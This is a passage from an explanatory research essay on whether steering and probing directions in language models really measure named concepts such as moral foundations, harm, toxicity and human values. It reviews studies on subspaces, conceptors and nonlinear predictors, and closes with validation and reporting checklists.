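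The results didn't support moral foundations theory either. It predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. At layer 7, the average cosine was 0.265 within these groups and 0.260 between them. However, there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10, and the test couldn't have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the cosines had fit the theory perfectly.

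The samples were also small, with 32 training pairs per foundation for directions in 2,048 dimensions. In a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson extracted new directions from five published vignettes per foundation. Between the two datasets, directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations from the same dataset were more alike, with cosines averaging about 0.41 in the original data and 0.42 to 0.62 in the vignettes. Campbell and Fiske designed their matrix to expose this pattern, in which the source of the data affects the results more than the trait does. Five vignettes give very noisy directions, and a shared neutral baseline probably raised the second set of figures, but the result is still weak support for the claim that a direction measures loyalty in particular.

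### How the comparison affects the answer

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and reached a more pluralist conclusion. They used about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations. They compared each foundation with the other foundations or with unconventional but not immoral breaches of social norms, rather than with neutral text.

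These comparisons are reasonable, but they partly determine how similar the directions look. Suppose each foundation adds a vector of length 1 to the activations, social norms add another, and all these vectors are perpendicular. The table shows the cosine between the directions for any two of the five foundations, with and without an additional vector of length 1 shared by all the moral texts.

| Comparison text | With a shared moral part | Without one |
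|---|---|---|
| Matched neutral text | 0.50 | 0 |
| The other four foundations | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Social norms | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Comparing moral foundations with each other is a form of centring, which removes what they share, so it can't show whether a common moral axis exists. Using social norms as the shared comparison group makes the directions look more alike than they are. Matched neutral text works better in this example, but the resulting directions also include any emotional difference between moral and neutral sentences.

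For their main evidence, Yu and colleagues scored Reddit posts that human readers had labelled by foundation, rather than using cosines. In all 35 combinations of foundation and base model, the foundation's posts scored higher on its vector than the social-norm texts did, at the layer where the separation was greatest. The separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the distributions overlapped heavily even in the best case.

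The vectors' success on human-written posts is good evidence that they aren't just artefacts of the scenarios. It is weaker evidence for pluralism, because a single axis running from unconventional to immoral could pass all 35 tests. Showing that care and loyalty are separate would require a care vector that distinguishes posts about care from posts about loyalty.

A general difference in sentiment is unlikely to explain all five vectors, because on average the loyalty scenarios were worded more positively than the social-norm ones and the authority scenarios were worded more negatively.

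Steering provided further support. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, stronger steering produced a roughly proportional rise in agreement with that foundation on a moral questionnaire. Steering also changed how the models described their politics, in line with the known link between conservatism and the loyalty, authority and sanctity foundations. This fits the nomological network from human psychology, but Jung and colleagues' results suggest that questionnaire answers may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere.

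Neither study settles the dispute between pluralism and a single moral dimension. A model can have both a common moral component and separate foundations, and Reblitz-Richardson's cosines suggest that OLMo-2 does. Researchers can emphasise either one by choosing different comparison texts.

### Harm within the moral subspace

If morality reduces to harm, the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones should lie mostly within the space of moral directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much of the harm direction's length falls inside a subspace for the moral foundations. The fraction was 0.18 in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and 0.11 in some smaller reasoning models, compared with about 0.04 for a random direction. The first two fractions correspond to about 3% and 1% of the harm direction's squared length.

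The overlap between moral and harm representations varies between models. In OLMo-3, the reported overlap was much larger, at 0.46, using a moral subspace derived from moral stories, fables and an ethics benchmark. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single harm direction covered only 3.6% of the moral directions that influenced refusal.

An overlap of 0.18 is weak evidence that harmfulness and immorality are different things inside a model. People do distinguish the two in some cases, such as a harmless betrayal or an innocent question about a lethal dose. But the harm direction came from requests to a chatbot and the foundation directions from statements about people's conduct, so the texts differed as well as the concepts. The earlier comparison between two moral datasets gave cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 for the same foundation, so a change of dataset alone might produce an overlap this low.

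## Subspaces, separate scores and limited uses

If toxicity or morality has several parts, researchers can give each part its own direction and report the scores as a profile. A moderator would then see that a comment scores high for threats and low for slurs, rather than seeing only one toxicity score. A profile needs more validation than a single direction because it assumes that the list of parts is sensible and that every direction measures what its name suggests.

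Profiles can improve control. Steering GPT-2 with Cho, Kim and Ko's five toxicity probes left less than half as much toxicity as steering it with one. For understanding what the scores mean, a profile helps mainly by leaving open a decision that is already built into a single score.

### The weights inside a single score

Suppose three directions score two texts for slurs, threats and insults, and a team combines the scores into one toxicity figure.

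| | Slurs | Threats | Insults | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Text B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Text B is more toxic with equal weights. Text A becomes more toxic once slurs get more than about 36% of the total weight, if threats and insults are still weighted equally. No experiment on activations can determine which order is right, because that depends on a normative decision about how bad a slur is compared with a threat.

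When a construct is formative, a single direction makes this decision without anyone noticing. Let πₖ be the share of toxic examples that belong to kind k, and dₖ the average difference between those examples and their harmless partners. A text's score on the pooled difference-in-means direction, before scaling, is

h · v = π₁(h · d₁) + π₂(h · d₂) + … + πₙ(h · dₙ)

Each weight is therefore a proportion in the dataset multiplied by the length of the corresponding difference. In the first Jigsaw competition's data, 449 of the 15,294 toxic comments are labeled as threats, so threats make up about 3% of the examples used to compute a pooled toxicity direction, a share hardly anyone would choose deliberately.

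With a profile, a team can explicitly choose how to use the scores. It might flag any text that scores above 0.5 on any of the three directions, which would catch both A and B. It would still have to check that 0.5 means something similar on each scale.

Separate directions also let researchers test whether the parts are related as a theory predicts. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 20 human values, such as benevolence and conformity. Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory arranges these values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. A single direction couldn't reproduce this pattern, because a circle needs two dimensions.

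In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the cosines between difference-in-means directions had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the theory's predictions, and a method based on SAEs reached 0.51. Three methods that train a vector directly to favour the desired answers reached only 0.03 to 0.12, although they steered the model towards the target value about as well. An ordinary steering test would therefore have missed that the first two methods better captured how the values relate to each other. Vectors that matched the theory also had more predictable side effects, since steering towards one value tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones.

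The gap between the two groups of methods remained when Abootorabi and colleagues used fresh examples or paraphrased the old ones. Many of the texts carry labels for several values, which could make those values look related. On a subset that favoured texts with one label, the correlations fell but stayed significant. They were also lower in the instruction-tuned version of the model, at 0.24 for difference-in-means and 0.33 for the SAE method.

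A profile doesn't provide independent controls. Steering one category of behaviour can have unintended effects on others, which *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes to subspaces that the behaviours share.

### Subspaces

A subspace contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions u₁ … uₖ. A text's score can then be the length of its projection:

√((h · u₁)² + (h · u₂)² + … + (h · uₖ)²)

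This assumes the concept fits in a flat region with only a few dimensions. Squaring also removes the sign, so a very kind comment and a very cruel one could both score high.

Adding a direction to a subspace can never shorten an activation's projection onto it, because the projection's squared length gains a term that can't be negative. The larger subspace therefore retains at least as much of a text's activation, whatever researchers call it. The number of dimensions also depends on a cutoff. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) counted the fewest dimensions that held 98% of the energy, and consistently found 60 to 70 in an experiment on factual recall. The paper cautions that this isn't a "true" number, since another threshold or estimator would give a different one.

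Singh and colleagues object that subspaces derived from activation statistics may predict toxicity without causing it. Duan and colleagues' random-subspace control partly answers this objection. Their list of bad words helped but was not essential. Removing the subspace lowered Qwen3-8B's toxicity score from 0.452 to 0.253 with the list and to 0.298 without it, though without the list the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. These results improve control over the model, but they do not resolve the doubts about the name "toxicity".

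### Conceptors

A conceptor is a softer version of a subspace. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 for recurrent neural networks, and Postmus and Abreu applied them to language models in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024). Instead of keeping some directions and discarding the rest, a conceptor keeps a fraction of each one. Given a cloud of activations x₁ … xₙ, it is the matrix

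C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, where R = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

I is the matrix that leaves every activation unchanged, and α sets how much the conceptor lets through. Let r be the average squared score of the activations on one of R's principal directions. The fraction the conceptor keeps along that direction is

r / (r + α⁻²)

With α = 1, the conceptor keeps 90% of an activation's length along directions where r is 9, 50% where r is 1, and 9% where r is 0.1. Some researchers first subtract the average activation, so that r measures only how much the texts' activations vary along a direction. If the sentences in a sentiment dataset vary most by topic, the conceptor will then preserve topic best.

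In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression to 200 sentences each. On 500 new prompts, steering Gemma-2-9B with the sentiment conceptor strengthened the target in 72% of cases, as measured by classifiers, compared with 56% for a mean-difference vector. But that vector was the average of both positive and negative texts minus the average of random ones, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary difference-in-means.

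They also treated a conceptor's effective number of dimensions as a sign of the concept's complexity. In Gemma-2-2B, the numbers were 196.4 for sentiment, 197.3 for political leaning and 197.8 for depression. Since 200 sentences can't span more than 200 dimensions, these figures mostly reflect the sample size.

The same group's follow-up, *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), separates the effect of extra dimensions more clearly. Using 20 directions instead of one preserved 7 percentage points more of each new sentence's activation for sentiment and 15 more for political stance. Conceptors fitted to sentiment or political texts did better than those fitted to neutral texts on the same topics in all 40 comparisons, so topic alone doesn't explain what they preserve. However, a single direction was better than the 20-dimensional version at predicting which side of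 a contrast a text was on in 25 of 30 settings.

The extra dimensions didn't help with steering either. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had an AI judge compare steered and unsteered answers from five models. They counted how often the steered answer expressed the target more strongly, with ties counted as failures.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full conceptor | 47.1% |
| Conceptor reduced to one direction | 50.1% |
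| Adding the difference in means | 13.4% |
| Asking for the target in the prompt | 74.4% |

Conceptors steered much better than simple addition, but a conceptor limited to one direction did at least as well as the full version. The improvement must therefore come from how the method changes the activation, not from a richer representation of the concept.

### Splitting and cleaning a vector

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) kept the usual contrast set but tried to separate the resulting vector into parts. They paired each activation from unsafe answers with the most similar one from safe answers and trained an SAE with only 16 latents on the differences. An AI judge named each latent by comparing answers with and without steering.

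In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the "unsafe" vector split into parts for cyberattacks, explosives, human trafficking and misinformation, among others. The parts also had more consistent effects than the whole vector. A judge named the main concept that steering had added to the answer to each of 128 instructions, and the researchers measured how similar these names were. On average, the names were more similar for the parts than for the whole vector in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In the exception, the whole "unsafe" vector was consistent because it mostly made the model write about cyberattacks.

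Splitting a vector makes its meaning clearer, or at least shows which narrower concepts a broad label covers. Hiramatsu and colleagues used AI judges to discard unclear or irrelevant parts, and this selection accounts for some of the measured gain, since it also made random differences more consistent. The parts aren't very stable across models and layers. Hacking appeared in all four combinations of model and layer, but explosives appeared in two and human trafficking in one. A consistent part can also be trivial. When Hiramatsu and colleagues split a vector for medical text, one part represented frequent use of the word "patients".

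Researchers can also use a subspace to clean up a vector while keeping it a single direction. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, look for directions along which texts with the target concept vary more than texts about other concepts. They then keep only the part of the difference-in-means vector that lies along those directions.

They tested this by planting a confound. For ten concepts, they built a dataset in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The uncleaned vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the planted topic and lost 46% of its steering score. The cleaned vector had a cosine of 0.07 and lost 12%. Few studies of steering test discriminant validity this directly, and here cleaning improved both how well the vector steered and how specifically it represented the concept. In ordinary use, the cleaned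 vectors also steered better than six other methods in all 12 combinations of model and task, although prompting did better on one of the four tasks.

This kind of cleaning removes only confounds that the other concepts' texts share. If swearwords appeared only in the toxic texts, the method would treat swearing as part of toxicity.

### Nonlinear predictors

A concept may not correspond to any flat boundary. In the earlier example, two kinds of hateful text are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and harmless text is at (0, 0). No single direction separates both kinds from harmless text, but a rule that squares the first number does. The rule works even if the two kinds have nothing in common except that they differ from harmless text.

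Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained a predictor at every layer, extracted the directions that mattered most to each predictor, and trained a final predictor on the scores from all layers. The table gives their results on ToxicChat, a set of labelled chatbot conversations. The F1 score combines the share of toxic texts that a predictor catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

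| Predictor | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, best single layer | 0.648 | 0.734 |
| Nonlinear, best single layer | 0.566 | 0.686 |
| Linear, all layers | 0.687 | 0.754 |
| Nonlinear, all layers | 0.722 | 0.751 |

The best version on the smaller model scored 0.729 and was linear within layers and nonlinear across them. Most of the benefit came from combining layers, and on the larger model nonlinearity added nothing. These gains are only in prediction, and a more flexible predictor can also raise its F1 score by learning the annotators' mistakes more closely.

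### Matching the evidence to the use

Someone who only needs a working filter may not care what its score means. Psychometrics partly supports this attitude, because Messick tied validity to how a score is used. The psychometrician Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure in which researchers state the intended use, write out every inference between the score and the decision, and test the doubtful ones. Modest claims then need less evidence than ambitious ones. For example, a monitor that sends suspicious requests to a human reviewer may only need to predict, accurately enough, which of them the reviewer would block.

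Even this modest claim depends on the inputs the monitor receives. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is 97% accurate. If only 100 of 100,000 real requests are harmful, it will flag 95 of them along with 999 harmless ones, so about one flag in 12 will be correct.

Users also change their behaviour, especially if they want to get past the monitor. A team that doesn't know what its direction measures has little basis for predicting how that direction will score new kinds of input. Construct validity has practical value too, because a score that tracks harm itself should keep working when the vocabulary changes.

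| Use | Evidence needed | Does the name have to be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Catches and false alarms on a representative sample of real inputs, including attempts at evasion, with new tests when the model or its users change | No, if people treat a flag only as a reason to look |
| Steering control | A larger effect than random directions, a comparison with prompting, judges independent of the original labels, and tests for side effects | No, if the tests cover the behaviours that matter |
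| Fairness audit | Agreement between independent proxies for the group, checks against related attributes such as informality, and tests on matched and realistic cases | Yes, because the finding is about a named group |
| Scientific claim about the model | New datasets, omitted kinds, neighbouring concepts, and removal as well as steering | Yes, because the name is the claim |

Evidence that a direction works for one use doesn't show that it works for another. A colleague who finds a direction labelled "harmfulness" may assume that it suits any task involving harm. A more specific name, such as "resembles requests our reviewers blocked", is clumsier but would prevent some misuse.

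### What to report before naming a direction

A paper that gives a direction the name of a broad concept should report:

- a definition of the concept, and whether the authors treat it as a common cause or a sum of parts
- the kinds of example in the contrast set, how many there are of each, who labelled them, and what the comparison texts were
- the model, layer, token and extraction method, how the authors chose them, and whether they subtracted an average direction
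- how similar the direction is when extracted again from fresh samples, paraphrases and a different source
- how well it detects a kind of example left out of the extraction
- how it compares with directions for neighbouring concepts, such as profanity and negative sentiment, extracted from the same data
- the effects of adding and removing it, next to those of random directions, and any changes in other behaviour
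- the use the authors have in mind, and the inputs on which the direction fails
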